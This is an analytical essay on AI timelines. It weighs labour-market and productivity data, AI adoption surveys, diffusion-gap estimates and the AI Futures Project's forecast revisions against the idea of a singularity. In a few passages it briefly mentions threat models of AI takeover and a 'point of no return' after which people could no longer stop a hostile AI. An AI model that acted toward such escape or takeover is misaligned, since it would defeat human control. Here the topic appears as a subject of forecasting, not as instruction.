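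These calculations assume that the later steps will come at the same pace as the early ones, and the grades can't show that. Progress in 2025 consisted mostly of better coding agents and higher revenue, which people who expect AI to spread slowly could also have predicted. The disputed steps come later, when AI takes over research.

Some developments in *AI 2027* are also arriving faster than others. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the world in December 2026 would be roughly where *AI 2027* placed it in July 2026, although research at Anthropic may be slightly ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate is right.

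## Which cultural and economic changes have come so far

AI proved famous theorems in 2026, but most people's working lives changed much less. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November, its lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

Both *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change allow for low unemployment so far. It fits less well with forecasts of years of upheaval before superintelligence. *A Medium Scenario* is the easiest of these to check, because it forecasts that employers will almost stop hiring for office work by summer 2027.

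### Missing hires

Vinge expected true technological unemployment as the singularity approached. If AI is reducing office work in the United States, it is mostly because companies are hiring less, rather than laying people off. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and a group called RAISE US. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

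The size of the gap depends on which years set the trend. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extended the 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9 per cent a year and found about 3 million jobs missing. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same industries, but raising the trend's annual growth by half a percentage point would alone add more than a million missing jobs, because the trend would be about 3.5 per cent higher after seven years.

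It is also hard to blame AI for the start of the decline. In April 2023 AI could do very little office work unaided, and companies had just finished an unusual burst of hiring after the pandemic lockdowns. The Burning Glass researchers accept that the end of that burst and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap. Their figures on job adverts are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In industries that use AI heavily, the share of adverts for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed.

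Companies have announced far fewer layoffs. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026 that employers blamed on AI, or about 5,000 a month, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The count excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

The number of layoffs attributed to AI also depends on the reasons employers choose to give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers attribute to AI each month, and its figure fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* reports that the figure rose back to 20,992 in November. The 97 per cent drop between May and October did not reflect a similar drop in AI's usefulness, so these numbers are a poor guide to how much work AI is taking over.

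When Barclays announced about 5,000 job cuts in October, its chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". Observer's *Barclays’ A.I. Bet Signals a New Era for Corporate Hiring* (2026) also reports that the head of Yale's Budget Lab suspects some chief executives of blaming AI for cuts that have more to do with tariffs and interest rates.

A better test is to compare companies that use AI with companies that don't. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, surveyed employers and workers in 2026. Its report *The employment impact of AI* concludes that AI is not displacing workers on a large scale. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) gives the figures. Of the companies that use AI, 11 per cent had cut staff in the past year and 39 per cent had added staff. Of those that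 don't, 12 per cent had cut staff. Only 9 per cent of the AI users that made cuts said AI had played a large part. That is about one in every hundred companies that use AI.

Growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI, so this doesn't prove that AI is harmless to jobs. The survey also found that, among employers who said AI played some part in their job cuts, 47 per cent said inexperienced staff had suffered more, while only 9 per cent said the opposite.

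A few occupations have already changed a great deal. Goldman's economists found that employment in American call centres was 39 per cent below its trend. Across occupations, they found that each ten percentage points of exposure to AI went with job growth only 0.1 percentage points slower per year. If that relationship held for ten years, an occupation with 50 per cent exposure would have about 5 per cent fewer jobs than it would with no exposure.

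Unemployment could still rise suddenly. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, but finds that companies have historically held off on automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, the next recession could bring several years' worth of these layoffs at once, and people might wrongly blame whichever model had just come out. The current unemployment rate also makes the job market look stronger than it is. It fell in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because 178,000 people left the workforce.

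So far, the drop in entry-level adverts is tiny compared with the near-total hiring freeze that *A Medium Scenario* expects by next summer. The evidence is a much weaker test of *AI 2027*, because the main events in that story happen inside one company. In it, junior programmers are struggling to find work by the end of 2026, and Goldman does report rising unemployment among young technology workers. But the after-effects of the hiring boom could also cause that.

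### A building boom with little extra productivity

Companies have spent heavily on data centres, but this has added little to American output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened if spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP. But about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count towards American GDP, and Furman estimates that the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

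The stock market boom that came with it made shareholders richer, and they spent more. Together, the two booms raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. A 0.6 per cent rise is about ten weeks of growth in an economy growing at 3 per cent a year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would require growth of 19 per cent a year for four years.

Furman's estimates cover spending on AI, not any gain from using it. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". American labour productivity grew by about 2.5 per cent in the year to early 2026, but it can also rise when companies buy equipment or work their existing staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes both effects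 and grew by just 0.07 per cent.

Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity is still small and that the recent improvement probably comes from causes that predate generative AI. They think most of the transition is still ahead.

The OECD estimates that AI that companies have already adopted could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if they reorganise their work, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). Even at the higher rate, this would raise output by only about 6 per cent over ten years. The estimate covers only adoption to date, so better AI could raise output by more.

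The most visible new jobs are in construction. Goldman estimates that construction work connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Lichtenberg warns against weighing this figure against the 208,000 announced layoffs, because it is an estimate rather than a count of announcements, and because the building work ends when the data centres are finished. Builders may not have gained jobs overall, since Furman finds that spending on other non-residential construction, excluding power, fell by 13 per cent in a year.

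These figures are evidence against the common assumption that AI able to prove theorems and write most of a company's code would already have transformed the economy. We can't infer from them whether AI will transform it in three years or thirty. Strong productivity growth while people were still running AI research would be much more informative, because it would support the view that the economy changes well before superintelligence.

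### How many people use AI at work

Most adults in rich countries have tried AI, but far fewer use it for work every day. Survey results also vary widely depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use.

| Who uses AI | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in most OECD and G20 countries, at least occasionally | 60–75% | Nairametrics |
| Adults in the same survey, daily for work | Under 10% | Nairametrics |
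| Employed people in the eurozone, at work at least weekly | 44% | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Employed people in the eurozone, at work daily | About 18% | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Workplaces in the United States | 25% | Lichtenberg |

The eurozone figures come from an August 2026 European Central Bank survey, summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. The survey's 18 per cent may be closer to the OECD's figure than it looks, because it leaves out people without jobs. If 60 per cent of adults work, 10 per cent of all adults is nearly 17 per cent of workers.

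Lichtenberg reports that AI adoption among American companies is 2.3 percentage points ahead of what they predicted six months ago. But the OECD found that the gap in adoption between large and small companies grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025, and that many adopters still use basic tools for isolated tasks.

Among people who use AI at work in the eurozone, 56 per cent said they got more done and 47 per cent said they did better work. Those who got no more done most often blamed the time it took to check and correct the results. These answers fit the argument that AI spreads slowly because organisations have to adapt to it. But they could also fit the early years of a much faster change, since ChatGPT is only four years old.

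### The diffusion gap

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates what AI can do from what it is doing. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. The "diffusion gap" is the time between AGI's arrival and AI doing at least half of those jobs. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will be shorter than ten.

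Alexander bases his estimate of how long AGI will take to spread on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster than the computer in nearly every way so far, so he takes ten years as a reasonable middle estimate for AGI. It could take much less time because AGI could manage its own introduction. A company that adopts computers needs an IT department, security experts and specialist software, but AGI could do that work and plan the staff's training. Regulation is the main reason to expect a longer wait, though Alexander thinks the delay it causes has limits, since Waymo's self-driving taxis were held up by regulation for only about five years.

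He also estimates how long it will take to get from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. He gives a 50 per cent chance that this "superhuman gap" will be shorter than four years. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2034 and superhuman AI follows four years later. The length of the diffusion gap then determines what happens first:

| Milestone | With a two-year diffusion gap | With a ten-year diffusion gap |
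|---|---|---|
| AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs | 2034 | 2034 |
| AI does half of them | 2036 | 2044 |
| AI is smarter than top geniuses in most fields | 2038 | 2038 |

The AI is equally capable whether the gap is short or long. If the gap is short, AI transforms office life two years before superhuman AI arrives. If it is long, superhuman AI arrives six years before AI does half the office work, and the decade before it arrives, from 2028 to 2038, could look fairly ordinary to most workers.

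Alexander thinks AI is more likely to surpass the geniuses before it does half of knowledge work, because his middle estimate for the superhuman gap is shorter than for the diffusion gap. But if the two gaps are independent, his estimates imply at least a 19 per cent chance of the opposite order. He sees a 25 per cent chance of a diffusion gap under three years and a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman gap over four, so both would happen 12.5 per cent of the time. Diffusion gaps of three to ten years, combined with superhuman gaps longer than ten, add another 6 per cent.

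The gaps probably aren't independent, though. Whatever makes AI superhuman quickly would also make it better at organising its own spread. In the ten-year case above, superhuman AI would exist from 2038 and might complete that spread well before 2044. Regulators could still prevent this by refusing permission.

The order also depends on the endpoint. Alexander considers a more demanding one: AI that could advance technology by a century in a single year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives an even chance that it will come within ten years of AGI, the same as for the diffusion gap. The change in office work is then about equally likely to come before or after that endpoint.

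Today's low daily use does not show that the gap will be long, because the gap begins only when AI can do 90 per cent of the jobs. Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest that AI cannot do that yet. Companies may adopt AI much faster once it no longer needs constant checking.

### Companions, well-being and rights

Kurzweil and *AI 2027* both predicted that AI would change people's friendships before superintelligence arrived. *A Medium Scenario* goes further, describing a future in which many young adults have no close human friends.

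Zvi's newsletter, thezvi, describes an observational study in which Anthropic looked for effects of Claude use on the well-being of 2,000 users. They were about as satisfied with life as the general public, and how much they used Claude had no discernible link with their well-being. Their sense of their own abilities fell slightly over six months, especially among young adults. Those who felt resigned to using AI reported lower well-being than those who thought it extended what they could do.

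This is weak evidence against the gloomier predictions. Anthropic was studying its own product, and Zvi points out that Claude's users are a highly selected group. Someone who uses Claude to write software may have little in common with a teenager who talks to an AI companion every evening. Six months is also too short to show what happens to people who grow up with an AI companion.

People are already arguing about whether AI systems could deserve rights, a question MacAskill and Moorhouse listed among the problems legislators might face during an intelligence explosion. According to Zvi, the Center for AI Safety has published a paper that proposes "neutralization", changing AI systems so that nobody has grounds to claim they deserve rights. Zvi thinks this would make the systems less capable and less safe, and that anyone worried about creating beings that deserve rights should consider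 not building them. Kurzweil predicted that in 2029 people in general would believe machines that claimed to be conscious. A dispute among specialists does not fulfil this prediction. It could come true on any of the main views, because people could come to believe that a machine far short of superintelligence is conscious.

Vinge also expected writers to find the near future hard to picture, a sign that is even harder to test. Employment statistics don't show when a novelist gives up on a book set in 2035. To detect a trend, someone would have to ask writers the same question every year and separate those who found the future unimaginable from those who preferred another subject.

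### Resistance to AI

In the *AI 2027* scenario, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington by the end of 2026. Much of the actual opposition has been to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* describes this opposition as widespread, with demands ranging from milder restrictions to moratoriums on construction. Economists and investors expect the Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections to make data centres slower and more expensive to build. The Los Angeles Times names the high cost of living as one reason for the Republicans' defeat, so the vote was not a referendum on AI. But if computing power limits AI research, local opposition to data centres could delay a singularity.

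Companies might slow construction for financial reasons even without political opposition. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics calculates that the largest AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify continued spending at this level. He thinks they are very unlikely to earn that much. A slowdown would therefore not by itself show that the opposition had worked.

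AI companies have also begun to call for restraint. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded to growing concern about runaway AI by urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", KSL reports. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies. Sam Altman supported the idea, and OpenAI has since agreed to some form of it. In a second essay, Amodei described what he thought AI laws should include and the steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

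Amodei called for a slowdown in his first essay, which he published during the weeks when METR was documenting Anthropic's acceleration. No slowdown has followed yet. If one does, it will matter for forecasts such as Christiano's, which assume that development does not slow down.

The opposition and Amodei's call do little to show which of the main views is right, because people who expect a fast takeoff have long expected alarm, and those who expect slow diffusion cite public resistance as one of its causes. A law that measurably slowed the leading companies would be stronger evidence, because it would show that people could still control the pace.

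### Why milestones pass unmarked

Many of these changes happen without a noticeable event. Companies announce layoffs, but they usually tell nobody when they decide not to advertise a job. Economists can detect the missing jobs only by comparing employment with an expected trend, and they disagree about what that trend is.

A quarter of American workplaces now use AI, but some of the apparent growth since 2023 may come from a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover AI use in any part of a business, so earlier answers are not directly comparable.

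People also get used to AI's achievements quickly. Within weeks of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone Zvi quotes was already using the problem's name as a figure of speech, writing that AI had "solved the Riemann Hypothesis of one of my own hobbies". He felt both fascination and grief that a machine had got there first. Carollo and colleagues mention the solution of another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, only in a footnote. That is reasonable in a paper about the economy, because the proof was a historic advance in mathematics but did not immediately change most people's work.

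For the same reason, people can look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI is already here. Alexander writes that AI is in a certain sense "already 'smart' enough", because it can answer questions in quantum physics that are harder than most office work. But he also finds it confused, prone to making things up, and poor at acting on its own or understanding its situation. People who judge AI by the hardest questions it can answer may think AGI has arrived, while those who require it to be capable of 90 per cent of knowledge jobs will think it has not. Those who require it to actually do half of them may put the date ten years later still.

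## How uncertain dates blur the picture of the decade

Which ten years count as the decade before the singularity depends on the date given for it. That decade is nearly over if the dates in *AI 2027* are right, but it hasn't begun if Kurzweil's are.

One person's date can move by more than the gap between those two. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs the past forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, from his old statements. His median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, but by February 2025 it was 2028. That change moves the start of the final decade from around 2060 to 2018, when his median was still about fifty years away.

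### Different finish lines

Forecasters are often predicting the dates of different events. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz listed the main ones in his newsletter, thezvi. Forecasters may mean the time until AI has a particular ability, changes something in the physical world, or takes over AI research with no people involved. They may also mean the time until the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference, until a takeover that everyone can see, or until everyone's death.

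These events could be decades apart. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines the point of no return as the moment when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three years of AGI, 50 per cent within ten and 75 per cent within fifty, though he calls these numbers hand-wavy. If AGI arrives in 2034 and the point of no return in 2044, the decades leading up to them do not overlap.

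Kokotajlo's forecasts over the years are for different events. His 2018 figure comes from a question about machines matching human intelligence. In November 2020 he gave even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030, and in 2023 he was estimating when AI could do 99 per cent of remote jobs. The AI Futures Project plots all of these as forecasts of AGI. Its graph drops from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, and some of that drop may be due to the change of question.

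Vague wording makes this worse. After METR's study of Anthropic, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* likewise had to make the term "powerful AI" more precise before anyone could prove Anthropic's forecast of it right or wrong.

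### Whether 2030 belongs to the decade

Suppose everyone agrees to date the arrival of AGI and defines it, as Alexander does, as AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. On those odds, 2030 could fall before, during or after the decade leading up to AGI.

The year 2030 falls in the decade before AGI if AGI arrives between 2030 and 2040. Alexander doesn't give probabilities for those years, but we can estimate them by spreading his figures evenly between the dates he does give. By 2030, three of the seven years from 2027 to 2034 have passed, so the chance that AGI has arrived is 25 per cent plus three-sevenths of another 25, or about 36 per cent. The same method gives about 64 per cent by 2040. The difference, about 28 per cent, is the chance that 2030 falls in the decade before AGI.

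| Year | AGI has already arrived | Year is in the decade before AGI | AGI is more than ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| 2030 | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| 2035 | 52% | 23% | 25% |

The row for 2026 is based on AGI not having arrived yet. On these numbers, 2026 is slightly more likely than not to fall in the decade before AGI, but no particular year in the 2030s is. A description of "life in 2030, in the run-up to AGI" depicts a situation that is unlikely under Alexander's forecast, even though 2030 is only four years before his median.

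People who work together and use the same model can have very different spreads. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published these forecasts for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

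The early dates are within five months of one another, while the late ones are forty years apart. Late dates can also shift more than early ones when a single forecaster revises his estimates. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland's early, median and late dates for this milestone were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085. By August, his early date had hardly moved, but his median had moved by two and a half years and his late date by more than fourteen. The late dates have to allow for whatever the model leaves out, such as a shortage of training data or an unnoticed mistake, and there is no good way to quantify that.

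Changing the model's inputs can also move the date a long way. The original version relied on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of task length takes less time than the last, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

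In August the group added a method, now its preferred one, that depends less on that parameter. It starts from how much AI speeds up coding, which Kokotajlo put at a factor of 2, and assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. To reach the factor of 20 at which he expects an automated coder, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. He thought each doubling took five months, which gives 21 months and a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggested three and a half months, which brings the date forward to November 2027. A difference of six weeks in the doubling time, which nobody can measure well, therefore moves the date by half a year.

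### Which milestone comes first

Forecasters usually date milestones one at a time, and readers then order them by their medians. That order may be wrong because each date is uncertain. For example, superintelligence may not come before household robots, even if its median date is 2031 and theirs is 2041.

Suppose that a milestone X, such as a good household robot, and the singularity, S, each have a constant chance of arriving in any given year, and that neither affects the other. The yearly chance is then inversely proportional to the median wait, so the chance that X comes first is S's median wait divided by the sum of the two medians. If X has a median of 15 years and S a median of 5, that chance is 5 ÷ 20, or 25 per cent. If S has a median of 30 years instead, it is 30 ÷ 45, or 67 per cent.

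If the median wait for S is five years, X arrives during the last ten years before S about 19 per cent of the time. With constant odds, the time already spent waiting for S doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to take, so the median wait is still five years when X arrives. S therefore follows within ten years in three-quarters of the 25 per cent of cases where X comes first.

| Median wait for S | X comes before S | X comes in the ten years before S |
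|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25% | 19% |
| 10 years | 40% | 20% |
| 15 years | 50% | 19% |
| 30 years | 67% | 14% |

The middle column varies widely, while the last column barely changes. X usually comes after the decade when S is close, and often comes before it when S is far off. If the median wait for X is 15 years, the chance that X falls within the decade never rises above about 20 per cent, whatever the median for S. So on these assumptions, a forecaster who lists a dozen such inventions as features of the final decade should expect most of them to fall outside it.

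The weak point is the assumption that the milestones don't affect each other. Suppose only superintelligence could discover a certain treatment for ageing, and testing it takes exactly ten years. If S has a median of 5 years, the treatment has a median of 15, the same figures as before, but its chance of coming first is zero instead of 25 per cent. Or suppose S can't happen without X and always follows it by 15 years. If X has a median of 15 years, S has a median of 30, and X comes first every time instead of 67 per cent of the time. Two medians don't determine how likely each milestone is to come first, so a forecaster also has to say how the milestones depend on each other.

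The dates of AI milestones are strongly linked. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* makes the speed of each stage depend on the one before, since automated coding helps to produce better AI researchers. Milestones also share causes of delay. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, which could hold back AGI and everything that AGI would have helped to invent. So if one milestone is late, people should usually expect the others to be later too. Combining dates that were forecast separately will overstate how much the order of milestones could vary and understate how much the overall pace could vary.

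### How much of the change comes at the end

Even someone who knew the date of the singularity would need to know the shape of the curve leading up to it. The simplest curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date is y = C/(T−t), where y is output, T is the date of the singularity, t is the present and C is a constant. Output doubles whenever the time left halves. The table compares this curve with steady doubling every two years, with output set to 1 at the start of the decade.

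| Time left | C/(T−t) | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 1 |
| 5 years | 2 | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 5 | 16 |
| 1 year | 10 | 23 |
| 0.1 year, or about five weeks | 100 | 31 |

Steady doubling brings 41 per cent growth every year and ends the decade at 32 times the starting level. On the runaway curve, output doubles once in the first five years and later grows tenfold between one year and five weeks before the end. Halfway through the decade, people on the runaway curve would have seen much less growth than people on the steady one, and might well conclude that nothing unusual was happening.

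In some runaways, rapid growth becomes obvious earlier. In the earlier example of AI that improves its own software, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the level of software follows the fifth power of this curve. It would therefore grow 32-fold between ten and five years before the end, and 100,000-fold between one year and 0.1 years before it. Both curves run away at the same date, but nobody inside the company could miss the change in software five years before the end. Outsiders might miss it, because better software doesn't translate directly into output.

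Estimating the date from the growth rate is even harder. On the simple curve, the annual growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left, so growth of 10 per cent a year means that ten years remain. If the true rate is 8 per cent, twelve and a half years remain, and if it is 12.5 per cent, only eight years remain. Economists would struggle to measure the growth of world output precisely enough to tell these rates apart, and they would also have to know that the world was on this curve.

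### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The date predicted by a famous forecast based on this kind of curve has just passed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a runaway curve to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. Other species grow more slowly as they become crowded, but people can communicate and cooperate, so they supposed that a larger human population would be better at improving its living conditions and would grow faster. Their formula gives the population as 179 billion divided by the 0.99th power of the number of years left before 2026.87. The population reaches infinity at that point, which is about Friday, 13 November 2026.

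The decimal places were misleading, because the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Using the same formula and the population figures of his own day, Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of the date, according to the paper. Elizabeth I would have come within 110 years and Napoleon within 30. Each would have been wrong by roughly 15 to 25 per cent of the time left until that date.

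According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula did better than many professional projections in the 1970s and 1980s. Population began to fall below its predictions in about 1993, roughly halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday date. For a year before that date, the formula gives 179 billion people, while the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

So a runaway curve fitted two millennia of data and passed three decades of further tests, but still failed. More data would not have helped much. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) repeated the exercise with figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth since about 1700 extrapolates to a singularity in 2030. But the paper predicts that population will peak around that year instead. Runaway growth and growth that is about to peak can look the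 same until quite late, which is a strong reason not to trust a singularity date based only on a fitted curve. Forecasts based on what AI does inside companies are better in this respect because they at least describe a mechanism that someone can check.

### Ten details at 80 per cent

A story about the decade needs more than one date, so it can be unlikely as a whole even when each of its predictions is likely. Suppose it makes ten independent predictions, each with an 80 per cent chance of coming true. On average, eight would come true, but the chance that all ten do is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If each had a 90 per cent chance, the chance of all ten coming true would still be only 35 per cent.

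Real predictions aren't independent, so 11 per cent is only a guide. The chance that all ten come true could be as high as 80 per cent if they all depend on one thing, such as whether coding agents become reliable, or zero if some of them conflict. *AI 2027* makes far more than ten predictions, and it was not presented as likely. When it came out, Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about a fifth of the possibilities were faster.

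Lifland told AXRP that the group wrote the scenario because it didn't think there were good ones that tried to play events all the way through. Doing so forces a writer to fill gaps that a list of separate medians hides. If a model needs a certain data centre, someone in the story has to have paid for it two years earlier, and if a government is going to intervene, it has to have found out first.

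Kokotajlo gives a more practical reason, which Lifland and colleagues set out in August. If events roughly follow the story, a forecaster can use their pace so far to adjust its later dates, so the story can be useful even if nearly every month in it is wrong. The group has adjusted dates this way when grading its own predictions. At 75 per cent of the pace of *AI 2027*, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028.

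The method is limited because deciding whether the world is "roughly on track" takes judgement. By August the group thought the story's account of automated coding in early 2026 had been very close, but it saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the story places in the middle of the year. A single correction to the story's speed gives a better date for the automated coder, but we learn little about China from it.

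### Nineteen months of revisions

The AI Futures Project has documented the changes to its forecasts in unusual detail, which shows how much a careful forecast can move. The table gives its median forecasts for the two milestones it has followed longest. The January and April dates for AGI refer to top-expert-dominating AI.

| Forecast made in | Automated coding, Kokotajlo | Automated coding, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland |
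|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Not stated | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Not stated | Not stated |

The first row for coding gives dates for the superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the automated coder in the other rows. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* required a superhuman coder to complete its tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

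The dates moved later during 2025 mostly because the group rebuilt its model. The earlier version overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and correcting this made the predicted date for full automation of coding three to five years later. The group says this correction changed the dates more than anything that happened in the world.

Several newspapers then misreported the delay. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence, but this can't be compared directly with the original story's 2027. That had been the single most likely year, while 2034 was what the new model produced with Lifland's middle estimates for its inputs. The most likely year can easily be earlier than the median. If someone gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent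 in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread over later decades, the most likely year is 2027 and the median falls in 2029. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by two or three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) said that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. They had estimated that the length of task AI could do was doubling every five and a half months, and they shortened this to about four months. Kokotajlo had also thought that an automated coder would need to manage tasks that take a person three years. He lowered this to one year, based on his impression of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rather than on a measurement.

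The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI is making progress at the company 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group had also judged that events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*, but on this one measure they now put the world five months ahead of that scenario.

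All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of one before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. Their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, so in about two years it has moved three years away from that date and most of the way back.

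The group tried several methods, which give these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
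| Extending how productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The narrow range of about sixteen months is less reassuring than it looks, because the methods are less independent than they seem. They rely on data from one company, and METR's estimate, the most important input, is very uncertain. The group admits it doesn't yet know why its old model was wrong. When it also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the February date moved later.

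Other people who follow the evidence closely have moved less. Zvi thinks the change is in the right direction, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as part of a small group of people who know one another, most of whom still think the extreme dangers are a few years away. Forecasters also borrow from one another. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, so his timeline adds little independent support for theirs.

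In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the short forecasts rest on tests with clear answers, which make AI look better than it is at messy work. Data on how OpenAI's staff use AI show that the length of the real tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released equally detailed figures. The people who have shortened their forecasts are looking mainly at Anthropic, while Naam is looking mainly at OpenAI and Google, so both could be right about the companies they describe. I don't expect outsiders to settle the question until Anthropic publishes more. For now, the case for faster progress is much stronger than the case for any particular year.

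### Forecasts with a condition attached

The November forecast was made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The group adopted a similar condition in August, when it decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought much before then about whether to allow for slowdowns. Their published notes implied that they had allowed for them, but some of the group were assuming there would be none. Some of the earlier medians may therefore be based on different assumptions from the later ones.

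Assuming that nobody slows down AI development can change a forecast a good deal. Suppose that, under this assumption, a superhuman AI researcher has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and that there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out. The overall chance is then 70 per cent of 60 per cent, or 42 per cent. This moves the median arrival date past 2027, even though the technical assumptions are the same. A newspaper that leaves out the condition presents a forecast of what AI companies could do as a forecast of what they will do.

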